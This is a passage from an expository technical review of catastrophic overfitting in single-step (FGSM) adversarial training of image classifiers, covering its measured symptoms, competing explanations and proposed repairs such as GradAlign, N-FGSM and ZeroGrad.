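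Robust accuracy falls to zero on the training images too, so the network has overfit to the attack rather than to those images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), by the same three researchers, describes a different problem called robust overfitting, in which networks trained on PGD keep improving against attacks on the training images while they slowly get worse on attacked test images. The damage is much smaller than in the collapse. In one CIFAR-10 example that limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, stopping training early reduced the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. Robust overfitting also affects sound multi-step training, so a developer can have either problem without the other.

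The timing of the collapse helps explain why researchers had disagreed about FGSM training, because two people could run nearly the same recipe and get opposite results if one stopped before the collapse. Wong and colleagues report that the collapse is more likely with some choices, which include starting the perturbation at zero, using too large a step, and using certain learning-rate schedules or numbers of epochs.

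Li and colleagues ran FGSM training with the random start from 25 seeds, using a 100-epoch schedule that is common for PGD training, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. The success at 8/255 therefore depended partly on training for only 30 epochs, and even then the method sometimes failed. They also tested one successful run every ten batches and found that it had collapsed too, but recovered within a few batches. Researchers had missed this because they normally tested once per epoch.

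From this, Li and colleagues argued that the random start works by helping the network recover. To test this, they went back to the zero start and switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever robust accuracy on held-out images dropped. The network collapsed several times and recovered each time. When they put the random start back, collapses became much rarer, so it seems to help prevent them as well.

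### Early stopping

Because the collapse is abrupt, a test that takes little compute can detect it. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues attacked a single batch of training images with PGD-5. If accuracy suddenly dropped, they stopped training and kept the network from before the drop. Of the two runs that had ended at 0.00%, the zero-start run now finished with 38.86% accuracy under PGD-50-10, and the run with the random start and a step of 16/255 finished with 40.38%.

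The rescued networks, however, had a clean accuracy of only about 71%, compared with 85% to 86% for the runs that went on to the end. The zero-start runs stopped after about two thirds of the usual training time, well before the learning rate had finished falling, so the networks had probably not finished learning. Early stopping can detect the collapse, but it can't replace the training that the collapse cut off. At 16/255, robustness suffered too. With early stopping, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got a robust accuracy of 22.24% from the random start and 30.65% from PGD-10 training.

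### Two explanations of the random start

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start worked by making the training perturbations more diverse. Plain FGSM moves every coordinate by −ε or ε (or by 0 where the gradient is zero), so the network never trains on the values in between and can learn to resist only the extremes. In support, they found that when PGD attacked a collapsed network, many coordinates of the perturbations lay well inside the range from −ε to ε, whereas against a robust network most ended near the limits.

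The failure at a step of 16/255, or 2ε, fits this explanation, because a step that long moves every coordinate to the edge of the box from any starting point, so the perturbation again has no values in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion pointed out that the random start also makes the perturbation shorter, and that a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. A step of 2ε removes that shortening too, so the failure fits their explanation equally well.

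They calculated how much shorter it is. Take one coordinate, let u be its random start, and suppose the gradient there is positive. The step moves it to u + α, and clipping brings it back to ε if it has gone too far, which happens with probability α/(2ε). Averaging the square of the result over all values of u gives ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε). A negative gradient gives the same value by symmetry. Adding up the d coordinates and taking the square root yields their bound, which holds for steps up to 2ε:

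average Euclidean length of δ ≤ √d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) ).

The bound is nearly exact for inputs with thousands of coordinates. A plain FGSM perturbation has length √d · ε, so dividing the bound by √d · ε gives the length as a fraction of plain FGSM's. The table lists these fractions with the accuracies that Wong and colleagues measured at ε = 8/255.

| Step α | Length as a fraction of plain FGSM | Plain FGSM step of the same length | PGD-50-10 accuracy with a random start |
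|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.82 | 6.5/255 | 44.01% |
| 1.25ε | 0.89 | 7.1/255 | 46.06% |
| 2ε | 1.00 | 8/255 | 0.00% |

At a step of 1.25ε, the sum under the root is (0.333 + 0.781 − 0.326)ε² = 0.789ε², so the root is 0.89ε. At 2ε, the sum is (0.333 + 2 − 1.333)ε² = ε², so the root is ε, the full length. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the length, so the recommended step of 1.25ε reduces the error by about a fifth compared with 2ε.

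Andriushchenko and Flammarion then ran two experiments for which the explanations predict different results. In one, they trained on PGD-10 but pushed every coordinate of the finished perturbation to −ε or ε, so that the network saw only corners of the box. This should have failed if the values in between were essential. Over five seeds at ε = 8/255, the network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. FGSM training also uses corners but ended at 0.00%, so the result depends on which corner the attack finds.

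In the other experiment, they removed the randomness and kept the shorter length. Plain FGSM from a zero start gave 45.35% robust accuracy at 8/255 with a step of 7/255, and 36.35% with the full step of 8/255. The random start gave 45.60%. All three figures come from training with early stopping.

The corner experiment refutes the claim that training needs perturbations from the whole box. Free training had already cast doubt on it. In the loop above, δ starts at zero and moves in steps of ε, so each coordinate can only be −ε, 0 or ε, ignoring the clipping to valid pixel values. Wong and colleagues blamed these values for the earlier failures, but free training worked with them at 8/255.

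The case that length explains everything is weaker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 works up to 6/255 without early stopping, so the plain step of 7/255 would lie just outside that range. They also report that the random start with a step of 1.25ε extends the range to 9/255. By their formula, the random-start perturbations at 9/255 are as long as those of plain FGSM at 8/255, where plain FGSM collapses. The random start must therefore contribute something besides shortening.

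The MNIST comparison suggests the same conclusion. If the random sign and the gradient sign agree for half of the coordinates, the 2017 recipe of Tramèr and colleagues produces perturbations with 71% of the full length. The recipe that worked produces longer perturbations, with 82% of the full length, and gave better and steadier results. Although MNIST at 0.3 is a very different setting from CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the 2017 attack may have been too weak to train on, making the perturbation shorter was not enough to make training reliable.

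Later work suggests that noise also helps in another way. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), Niu, Zhang and colleagues added the noise to the image rather than to the perturbation. They report that this prevents the collapse at larger budgets too. If noise helped only by shortening the perturbation, moving it to the image should have removed the benefit.

### How the failure depends on the budget

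The random start postpones the collapse but doesn't prevent it. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 0% robust accuracy at 10/255, just beyond the range where the random start works. They found the same problem in free training and in training with two PGD steps. The table gives their PGD-50-10 accuracies without early stopping, averaged over five seeds. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

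| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 8 | 45.90% | 0.00% | 43.16% | 18.50% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods performed almost equally well at perturbation budgets (ε) up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4/255 on SVHN. As the budget grows, the methods with the crudest attacks fail first. The random start already fails on SVHN at 8/255, the budget at which it became known for working on CIFAR-10, so the ε at which one-step training stops working depends on the dataset.

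Some of the averages combine seeds that collapsed with seeds that did not. The 9.92% for PGD-2 on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 14 points, and the 14.30% on SVHN has one of 13.3. A developer who trained only one network at such a budget might see no problem. The 18.50% for free training on SVHN reflects a different failure, in which all five networks predicted the same class for every image.

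PGD-2 training can also collapse, so recomputing the gradient once is not always enough, and the risk extends to low-compute attacks in general. Andriushchenko and Flammarion linked the collapse to a sudden loss of local linearity and proposed a penalty called GradAlign to prevent it. The problem has remained a standard test for new methods. *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training among its baselines to compare how well other methods overcome the collapse.

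The ImageNet results fit the pattern less closely. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the CIFAR-10 network, at three perturbation budgets and again tested it with PGD-50-10.

| Budget | FGSM, zero start | FGSM, random start |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% |

Plain FGSM did not collapse at any of these budgets, and it scored higher than the random start at each one. The random-start run at 6/255 collapsed around the third epoch, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet runs could not be repeated with several seeds, so the random start's 0.1% at 6/255 may reflect one unlucky run. Wong and colleagues had reported success on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, but plain FGSM also succeeds at those budgets, so their result is not evidence for the random start.

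These results also suggest that large perturbation budgets may have contributed to the 2016 failure. The ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues kept only 29.1% accuracy at ε = 2 under an attack of two or three steps, while plain FGSM training in 2020 kept 42.1% under fifty steps with ten restarts. The two experiments differ in architecture, share of clean images and attack target, but the 2016 network had also trained on budgets of up to 16/255, far above the range where anyone had shown that one-step training works on ImageNet.

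## What happens inside the network when robustness collapses

The 2017 argument about degenerate minima shows how one-step training can reward a network that isn't robust. It does not explain why the same network is robust for many epochs before it collapses, or what changes inside it when it does. Researchers have since examined collapsing networks by measuring the shape of the loss around each image, the position of the decision boundary, the features the network relies on and how its weights move during training. Most of these change within the same few hundred weight updates, so it is hard to tell which change causes the others.

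### The loss stops being locally linear

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked gradient alignment through their CIFAR-10 run that collapsed around epoch 23. While accuracy under PGD fell to zero and accuracy under FGSM doubled, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. An alignment of 0.95 means that the gradient at a random point in the box is about 18 degrees from the gradient at the image. At 0.05 the two are nearly at right angles, so the gradient that FGSM uses gives almost no information about the slope elsewhere in the box. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped in the same way. In a network trained on PGD, alignment declined gradually.

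They also explain why FGSM training works at first. They prove that, in a one-layer convolutional network with random initial weights, alignment is at least 0.5 when the network has very many filters and image patches, and close to 1 when ε is small compared with the pixel values. In their ResNet-18, alignment fell from 0.85 at the start of training to 0.04 at the end. Random initialization therefore makes FGSM a good attack at the start, but nothing in the training objective keeps it that way.

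To see how a network loses gradient alignment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used FGSM at 10/255 to train a network small enough to inspect, with a single convolutional layer of four filters. It collapsed like the ResNet, so the collapse requires neither depth nor excess parameters. One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Its weights, and the weights applied to its output, grew far larger than those for the other three filters. When the researchers set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 back to its pre-collapse value of 0.71.

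The filter has this effect because of the ReLU that follows it, which passes on positive outputs and replaces negative ones with zero. A patch of the image contributes to the gradient only where the filter's output is positive. On a clean image, the Laplace filter's output was mostly negative. Adding weak random noise r made it positive on nearly half of the patches, so the gradient now came from different parts of the image. For a network with one filter, non-overlapping patches and equal outgoing weights, their formula for the alignment reduces to

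(patches active at both x and x + r) / √( (patches active at x) × (patches active at x + r) ).

If a filter is active on 2 of 100 patches in the clean image and 50 in the noisy one, with 1 in common, its alignment is 1/√(2 × 50) = 0.1. A filter that hardly responds to noise might have 50 active patches on each image and 48 in common, which gives 0.96.

The four-filter network shows that one component can destroy local linearity, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks. Their best causal evidence comes from adding a penalty on low gradient alignment during training. With the penalty, FGSM training no longer collapsed, even with perturbations of 32/255 or after 200 epochs. Preserving local linearity was therefore enough to prevent the collapse in these experiments, but they don't explain why a network without the penalty loses its linearity,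 or why it does so suddenly.

### Errors between the image and the training point

If the loss curves inside the box, a network may classify the FGSM point correctly but misclassify points between it and the clean image. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) measured how often this happens in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*. They took images that a network classifies correctly both clean and after FGSM, and tested 100 points along the line between the two versions. They define distortion as the share of these images for which the network misclassifies at least one of those points. The earlier example with the curved margin would count as distorted.

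A network trained with random-start FGSM at 8/255 for 200 epochs first showed distortion at epoch 22, just as its accuracy under PGD-7 fell sharply. The distortion disappeared around epoch 45, and robust accuracy recovered at once. The distortion returned after epoch 72, and the network never regained its robustness. Networks trained on PGD-2 or TRADES never showed distortion. The temporary recovery makes the link between distortion and robustness more convincing than a single collapse would, since the two changed together three times.

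Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fixed length of the training perturbation, not its direction. For each image, they tried several lengths along the attack direction and trained on the shortest one that caused an error. This training did not collapse. They then ran ordinary one-step training with the same average perturbation size in each epoch, but applied that size to every image, and this training did collapse. Because the average size was the same, the benefit must come from choosing the length for each image.

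Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found the same pattern in a network trained with plain FGSM (*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, 2021). After the collapse, the most damaging perturbation along the FGSM direction was only about 20% of the full length, or 1.6/255. They also resumed the run from just before the collapse and tested the network batch by batch, which shows the order of events.

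| Batches since resuming | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | Robust | Longer FGSM perturbations do more damage than shorter ones |
| 140 to 392 | Falls to zero | The nearest decision boundary moves closer; FGSM perturbations of all lengths become about equally harmless |
| 392 to 784 | Stays at zero | The input gradient grows quickly; short FGSM perturbations start to cause errors |

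In this run, the errors at short distances along the FGSM direction appeared only after PGD accuracy had reached zero, so they can't have caused the collapse. In the middle stage, FGSM pointed in a harmless direction and no choice of length would have helped much, which counts against the claim that only the length is wrong. Kim and colleagues' own batch-level measurements show distortion rising as PGD accuracy falls, but they used a random start and measured on training images, while Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used plain FGSM and test images. The order may differ between the two methods.

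Robustness can also collapse without distortion. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained a network on one step of DeepFool, which adapts the length of the perturbation to each image. At 8/255 this network lost its robustness too, though slowly, from about epoch 36 to epoch 65. No new boundary appeared along the attack direction, and longer perturbations still did more damage than shorter ones. Instead, the perturbations shrank until they were too small to be useful for training. The two collapsed networks have quite different decision boundaries, but in both cases the training attack had stopped finding errors that PGD could still find.

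### Three candidate causes in the perturbation

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli then tested whether a network's collapse depends on the training perturbation's length, its coverage of the box or its diversity.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the benefit of the random start to shorter perturbations. To test this, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli took perturbations made with a random start and stretched them to the Euclidean length of plain FGSM perturbations, which pushed some coordinates beyond ε. With a gradient step of 0.75ε and a budget of 8/255, the network trained on the stretched perturbations had 36.4% accuracy under PGD-50-10 after 200 epochs, while the network trained on plain FGSM perturbations had 0%. The two sets of perturbations had the same length, so their direction must matter as well.

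Step length does matter, however. With the same budget and schedule, plain FGSM training finished with 36.4% accuracy at a reduced step of 5/255, but with 0.1% at 6/255 and less than that at 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had succeeded with a step of 7/255, but they trained for 30 epochs and stopped early. A step that works in a short run may therefore be too large when training continues for longer.

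The 2020 corner experiment had already provided evidence against the idea that perturbations must cover the whole box, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found more. When they started the perturbation only from corners of the box, the best network reached 42.72% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 42.69% for the ordinary random start.

To test the role of diversity, they drew two random points in the box for each image, computed the gradient at a mixture of the two, and added the gradient step to one of them. Giving the other point more weight meant computing the gradient further from where the perturbation started. The perturbations stayed about equally diverse, but the collapse came earlier. Before the collapse, the variants had almost the same accuracy, as one would expect while the loss is nearly linear and it hardly matters where the attack computes the gradient. So random variation does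 not protect the network by itself, and the random start seems to work better when the gradient is computed at the point where the step begins.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli conclude that none of the three properties fully explains the collapse. All three are properties of the attack, but the cause may lie partly in what the network can learn from the images.

### Features that are easy to learn

Networks can classify images using non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Robust features survive the perturbation but are harder to learn. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) proposes that the collapse happens because it lets the network fit the data without learning the harder features. If the training attack stops working, the network can lower its loss with non-robust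 features even during adversarial training.

The features of a real dataset are hard to sort into robust and non-robust ones, so the paper's experiments add a simple pattern to every image. The pattern depends only on the image's class, and a scale factor controls its strength. If the pattern is strong enough, a linear classifier can separate the classes from the pattern alone. With the pattern present, one-step training collapsed at smaller values of ε than on the original images.

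This is one of the few experiments that provoke a collapse by changing something other than the attack. It shows that the data influence when the collapse occurs, which would help explain why SVHN and CIFAR-10 have different limits. It also shows that a planted, easy feature can bring on a collapse. But ordinary photographs contain no planted pattern, so the experiment does not show that easy features cause the collapses that occur when training on them.

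### The perturbation as a trigger

The easy feature might also come from the attack. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images so that the network later gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger is present and otherwise behaves normally. In one-step training, the FGSM perturbation depends on the true label, so it could serve as a trigger even though nobody planted one. This idea extends label leaking, with the added claim that the network processes the perturbation and the picture along separate pathways.

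A collapsed network can still classify clean images and resist the one kind of perturbation it was trained on. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with a perturbation limit of 16/255, a ResNet-18 trained using FGSM with a random start finished with 80.8% accuracy on clean images, 76.6% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD-10.

To test whether the perturbations contain a trigger, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the FGSM sign patterns for each class and added a training loss term that pushes each new pattern away from its class average. With this term, training did not collapse. The finished network had 34.0% accuracy under PGD-10, but stronger attacks reduced this to 21.0% (PGD-50) and 14.8% (AutoAttack). The network trained without the term had 0.0% accuracy under all three attacks, so discouraging a shared pattern helped. The term might also work in another way, such as by making the perturbations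 more varied.

Another of their measurements is harder to reconcile with triggers. The sign patterns for different classes had clearly distinct distributions at epoch 5, while the network was robust, but these distributions overlapped completely at epoch 20, after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradient now flows mainly through the pathway that handles perturbations. Yet a trigger that identifies the class should make the patterns easier to sort by class. The patterns can overlap despite triggers if the class-specific part is small compared with the rest of the perturbation, and Zhao and colleagues do describe the collapse as a case with weak triggers.

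In the random-label test by He and colleagues, collapsed networks could usually identify the label from the perturbation at 16/255, but less than half the time at 8/255. Yet collapsed networks typically classify most FGSM images correctly at 8/255. The trigger explanation, in which the perturbation carries a hidden code for the label, could therefore account for most of the FGSM accuracy at large budgets, but much of the accuracy at 8/255 must come from somewhere else. The obvious candidate is that the perturbation has become harmless, so the network can recognise the picture itself.

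### How the weights move

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the collapse through the weights. He retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, and the network collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in each of three runs. Every 100 batches he saved both the current weights and their exponential moving average, which the training code updates after every batch as

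average ← 0.9995 × average + 0.0005 × current weights.

The average mostly reflects the last few thousand batches. The table shows what happened between the last robust checkpoint and the next one.

| Measurement | Last robust checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, current weights | 73% | 80% |
| PGD-10 accuracy, current weights | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between training attack and PGD, current weights | 0.82 | 0.00 |
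| PGD-10 accuracy, averaged weights | 44% to 46% | 44% to 46% |

Measured at checkpoints every 25 batches, the steep part of the fall in robustness lasted only about 75 batches. The rise in clean accuracy is consistent with the network switching to non-robust features, which are useful as long as nobody attacks the image. Pan points out that once the training attack becomes harmless, the network is in effect training on clean images.

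The averaged weights stay robust partly because they change slowly. After 100 batches, the average still consists of 95% old weights, so it could hardly have followed the current weights by then. Runs with other one-step methods over longer periods are more informative. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs where the current weights collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed in only four, 6 to 24 epochs later. On CIFAR-100, they collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the data, 1 to 29 epochs later. Averaging therefore often delays the failure for a long time but doesn't reliably prevent it.

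Images lose their robustness at different times, and the sudden fall in the accuracy curve is the steepest part of this process. Of the validation images that were robust at first, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image did. On these images, the network tended to already have a small margin between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

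The change in the weights is also spread widely through the network. More than half of it, by squared size, was in eight large weight arrays in the later layers. But when Pan restored the 20% of arrays that had changed most to their earlier values, PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This is consistent with Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who could not find a single filter responsible in deep networks, and suggests that the four-filter network is a poor guide to where the damage lies in larger ones.

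Evaluators can miss the collapse entirely if they use a weak multi-step attack. Robust accuracy rose to 86% under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255, while under PGD-10 it was disappearing. Three such steps can move an input at most 6/255 from its starting point, which is less than the full budget, and each step relies on a gradient that has become misleading.

### Does the training loss change?

Pan's title claims that the training loss doesn't reflect the drift. To test this, he moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current weights and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point along it. He did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six before the collapse and six after. The training objective stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the six post-collapse paths, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly in the last part of the path.

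This seems to contradict Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who saw accuracy under the training attack double during the collapse. If the network suddenly classifies twice as many training examples correctly, the loss on those examples should fall a lot. Pan also saw FGSM accuracy rise.

Much of the difference probably comes from label smoothing, which Pan's training used at a strength of 0.4. Ordinary training uses a target probability of 1 for the true class. In the usual form of label smoothing, a strength of 0.4 with ten classes changes the target to 0.64 for the true class and 0.04 for each of the others. The table compares the losses with and without smoothing for a network that divides the remaining probability equally among the wrong classes.

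| Probability of the true class | Ordinary loss | Loss with smoothing of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 0.40 | 0.916 | 1.561 |
| 0.64 | 0.446 | 1.444 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 2.455 |

When the probability of the true class rises from 0.40 to 0.64, the ordinary loss halves, but the smoothed loss falls by only 7.5%. If the network then becomes more confident, the smoothed loss rises again, even though the answer is still right. The smoothed loss can't fall below 1.444, so a change of a few percent can be a sizeable part of its possible range. If Pan measured the smoothed loss, FGSM accuracy could have jumped while the objective stayed nearly flat.

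The comparisons also differ because Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the same network at different times, while Pan's percentages describe a path between two sets of weights from the same moment. One of these sets is an average that probably performs better than the individual checkpoints it came from. The loss could therefore fall over time while staying flat along the path. A more direct test would be to interpolate, with ordinary labels, between two unaveraged checkpoints, one from before the collapse and one from after.

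Without label smoothing, the training loss probably changes when robustness collapses. The simple CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues finished with a training loss nearly a hundred times lower under FGSM training than under PGD training, though the two losses come from different attacks and aren't strictly comparable. With ordinary labels, a collapsed network seems to minimize the one-step loss much better than a robust one, as the theory of degenerate minima predicts.

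Pan concludes that random noise in training moves the weights into the collapsed region, because the loss has almost no slope in that direction. His own results for plain FGSM fit this explanation poorly. He reports that the drift there has a persistent bias, which shifts the averaged weights too, so resetting the network to its average doesn't restore its robustness. A slope too small to notice over 100 batches can cause such a drift over thousands. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks recover for a short time after training on clean images and then tend to collapse again, which also looks more like a steady pull than chance.

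Pan found no loss barrier between the robust weights and the collapsed ones, so the training objective does not push a collapsed network back toward robustness. This would explain why networks trained with plain FGSM rarely recover on their own, although those trained with a random start sometimes do.

### Separating causes from symptoms

The measurements with the finest time resolution suggest that the training attack first diverges in direction from the PGD perturbation, then the network loses its robustness, and the loss surface becomes severely distorted last. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the training attack and the PGD perturbation declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy fell. In the run of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, the growth of the gradient and the errors close to the image came after PGD accuracy had reached zero.

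The cosine similarity between gradients can fall before accuracy does without causing the collapse. It can decline smoothly, while accuracy changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary, so the cosine would fall first even if both reflected the same process. Intervention experiments are better evidence. Penalising the loss of gradient alignment prevents the collapse, and adding an easy feature to the data brings it on at smaller perturbation sizes. Together, these results suggest that easy features draw the network away from robust ones, and that the loss of local linearity allows this shift because one-step training then no longer penalises it. No experiment has yet shown this whole sequence in a single network.

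Most of the other findings describe consequences of the collapse, or the collapse itself in different terms. Distorted decision boundaries appear late with one method and not at all with another. The weights move whenever the network changes, so their movement alone doesn't identify the cause.

One of Pan's networks, trained with a different one-step method, does not fit this account. Its cosine stayed at 0.854 until the end of training, and it had 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images but only 25.6% under PGD-50 on the test images. Pan attributes this to the network memorising the validation images, which is odd because those images were supposed to be held out of training. If the measurements are right, a high cosine on one set of images doesn't guarantee robustness on another.

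### How robust overfitting differs

Robust overfitting, the slow loss of robustness on new images during long multi-step training, can look like a mild form of this collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes that the two share a mechanism. The paper distinguishes features that belong to one class from those that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Shared features help a network rule out the other classes, but they also raise the score of a wrong class. Wei and colleagues argue that once the training loss is low, training can reduce it further only by giving up these shared features, which reduces robustness on new images.

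To measure this, they calculate how much each internal feature contributes to the correct class's score on attacked test images, then average these contributions within each class. They take the cosine between the averages for every two classes and add up the positive values. For ten classes, the highest possible total is 90. The table gives their results for multi-step training on CIFAR-10, at the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy and at the end of training.

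| Budget | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Shared-feature score, best | Shared-feature score, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 17.5 | 8.4 |

In a one-step run that collapsed, the score fell to 2.1 and robust accuracy fell to near zero. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features is also an underlying mechanism of the collapse, but their evidence is only a correlation. They report that networks with no adversarial training score low too, so a low score may accompany any lack of robustness. They also calculate the score on attacked images. A collapsed network misclassifies nearly all of these, and those errors could lower the score whatever caused the collapse.

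The two problems respond differently to the budget. In the table, the loss of robust accuracy between the best checkpoint and the end shrinks from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 points at 16/255. Catastrophic overfitting becomes more likely over the same range. (Below 8/255 they look more alike, since robust overfitting is also milder at small budgets.)

Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that catastrophic collapse and robust overfitting are distinct problems that need separate solutions. Their penalty on low gradient alignment prevented the collapse, but robustness on test images still declined slightly when they trained for more than 30 epochs. A developer can tell the two problems apart by running PGD on the training images. Accuracy under this attack keeps rising during robust overfitting and falls to zero in a catastrophic collapse.

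## Whether one-step training can be repaired

Most proposed repairs target one suspected cause of the collapse, such as curvature in the loss, perturbations of the wrong size, unstable gradient signs, leaked labels or drifting weights. A repair's success is only weak evidence for the explanation behind it, because many repairs work on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and their explanations disagree. The repairs differ more clearly in how much computation they need and in how well they work at larger perturbation budgets and on harder datasets.

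### Penalising curvature

GradAlign, the penalty proposed by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, puts their measure of local linearity into the training loss. With η for a random point in the box and both gradients taken with respect to the input, the loss is

L(θ, x + δ_F, y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( gradient at x, gradient at x + η ) ].

The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way and λ when they are at right angles. In the earlier curved example, with margin 1 − 6δ + 6δ² and a budget of 1, the FGSM loss was no higher than the clean loss, but GradAlign would have penalized the model by λ/2 on average. With one coordinate the cosine is either 1 or −1, and the slope at η has the same sign as the slope at the image only when η is below 0.5. That covers three quarters of the box, so the average cosine is 0.5.

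Reducing GradAlign's penalty requires differentiating an expression that already contains gradients, which takes a second backward pass through the first one. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) estimate in *ZeroGrad* that GradAlign takes two to three times as long as plain FGSM training. In the FastAT Benchmark, Pan and Yao measured a ratio of 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of downsized ImageNet pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds and PGD training took 28,575, so GradAlign was slower than the multi-step training it was meant to replace.

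ELLE, which Elias Abad Rocamora's group proposed in 2024, also penalises curvature but needs only loss values. It draws two random points a and b in the box, picks a point between them, and penalises

( L(ta + (1 − t)b) − t · L(a) − (1 − t) · L(b) )²,

with t between 0 and 1. A linear loss makes this zero. ELLE took about half as long as GradAlign on CIFAR-10, but it was much less reliable, since one of its three runs there had apparently collapsed.

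### Changing the perturbation

N-FGSM, from Pau de Jorge's group (2022), takes the random start further. It doubles the range of the noise and drops the final clipping:

η = a random point with each coordinate between −2ε and 2ε,
δ = η + ε · sign(gradient of L at x + η).

A coordinate can end up 3ε from its original value, three times as far as the attacker may move it at test time. The method needs no more gradient computations than plain FGSM.

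N-FGSM's success is hard to reconcile with the theory that noise helps by shortening the perturbation. If the noise and the gradient sign are independent, the average square of a coordinate of the perturbation is (2ε)²/3 + ε² = 7ε²/3. This makes the perturbation 1.53 times as long as plain FGSM's, while the 2020 random start made it 11% to 18% shorter. The gradient step is ε long in both N-FGSM and plain FGSM, so its length can't explain the difference either. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* describes the noise as an implicit regularizer of the loss, which seems to explain N-FGSM's success better.

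Kim and colleagues attributed the failure to the fixed length of the perturbation, so they choose a length for each image. The search needs only extra forward passes, and in the benchmark training took 6% longer than with plain FGSM. The network reached 84.8% accuracy on clean images and 51.5% under PGD-50, but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. This 13-point drop between the two attacks, compared with about 5 points for N-FGSM, suggests that some gradient masking remains. An evaluator who used only PGD would have ranked the two methods close together.

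ZeroGrad is based on the observation that FGSM moves a coordinate by the full ε even when its gradient is almost zero, so a small change in the weights can flip the sign and shift that coordinate by 2ε. Golgooni and colleagues add that robust networks have more input-gradient coordinates near zero, which would explain why the collapse comes late in training.

They also argue mathematically that the weight update becomes huge near a minimum, but their conclusion doesn't follow. The weights affect the one-step loss directly and through the attack, and the effect through the attack contains the derivative of the sign function, which is infinite at zero. Training treats the attack as fixed, so it computes only the direct effect, which stays finite. The infinite term does show that the usual condition for a minimum breaks down.

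Their measurements provide better support. The weights in three convolution kernels and the perturbations for a fixed batch both changed abruptly in the epoch when robustness collapsed. The perturbations changed smoothly when they set the smallest 35% of gradient coordinates to zero. But that run did not collapse, so the smoothness could be a result of the repair's success rather than its cause.

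ZeroGrad begins with the usual random start, computes the gradient there, and zeroes the fraction q of gradient entries with the smallest absolute values. It then takes a step of 2ε and clips the result, so coordinates with nonzero gradient entries land on the edge of the box, while the others keep their random starting values. For example, with ε = 8/255, a start of (2, −3, 5, −6)/255, a gradient of (0.9, −0.02, −0.5, 0.01) and q = 0.5, ZeroGrad gives (8, −3, −8, −6)/255. Without zeroing, the result would be (8, −8, −8, 8)/255. The two zeroed entries account for only 2% of the total absolute gradient, so the attack is almost as strong under the linear approximation.

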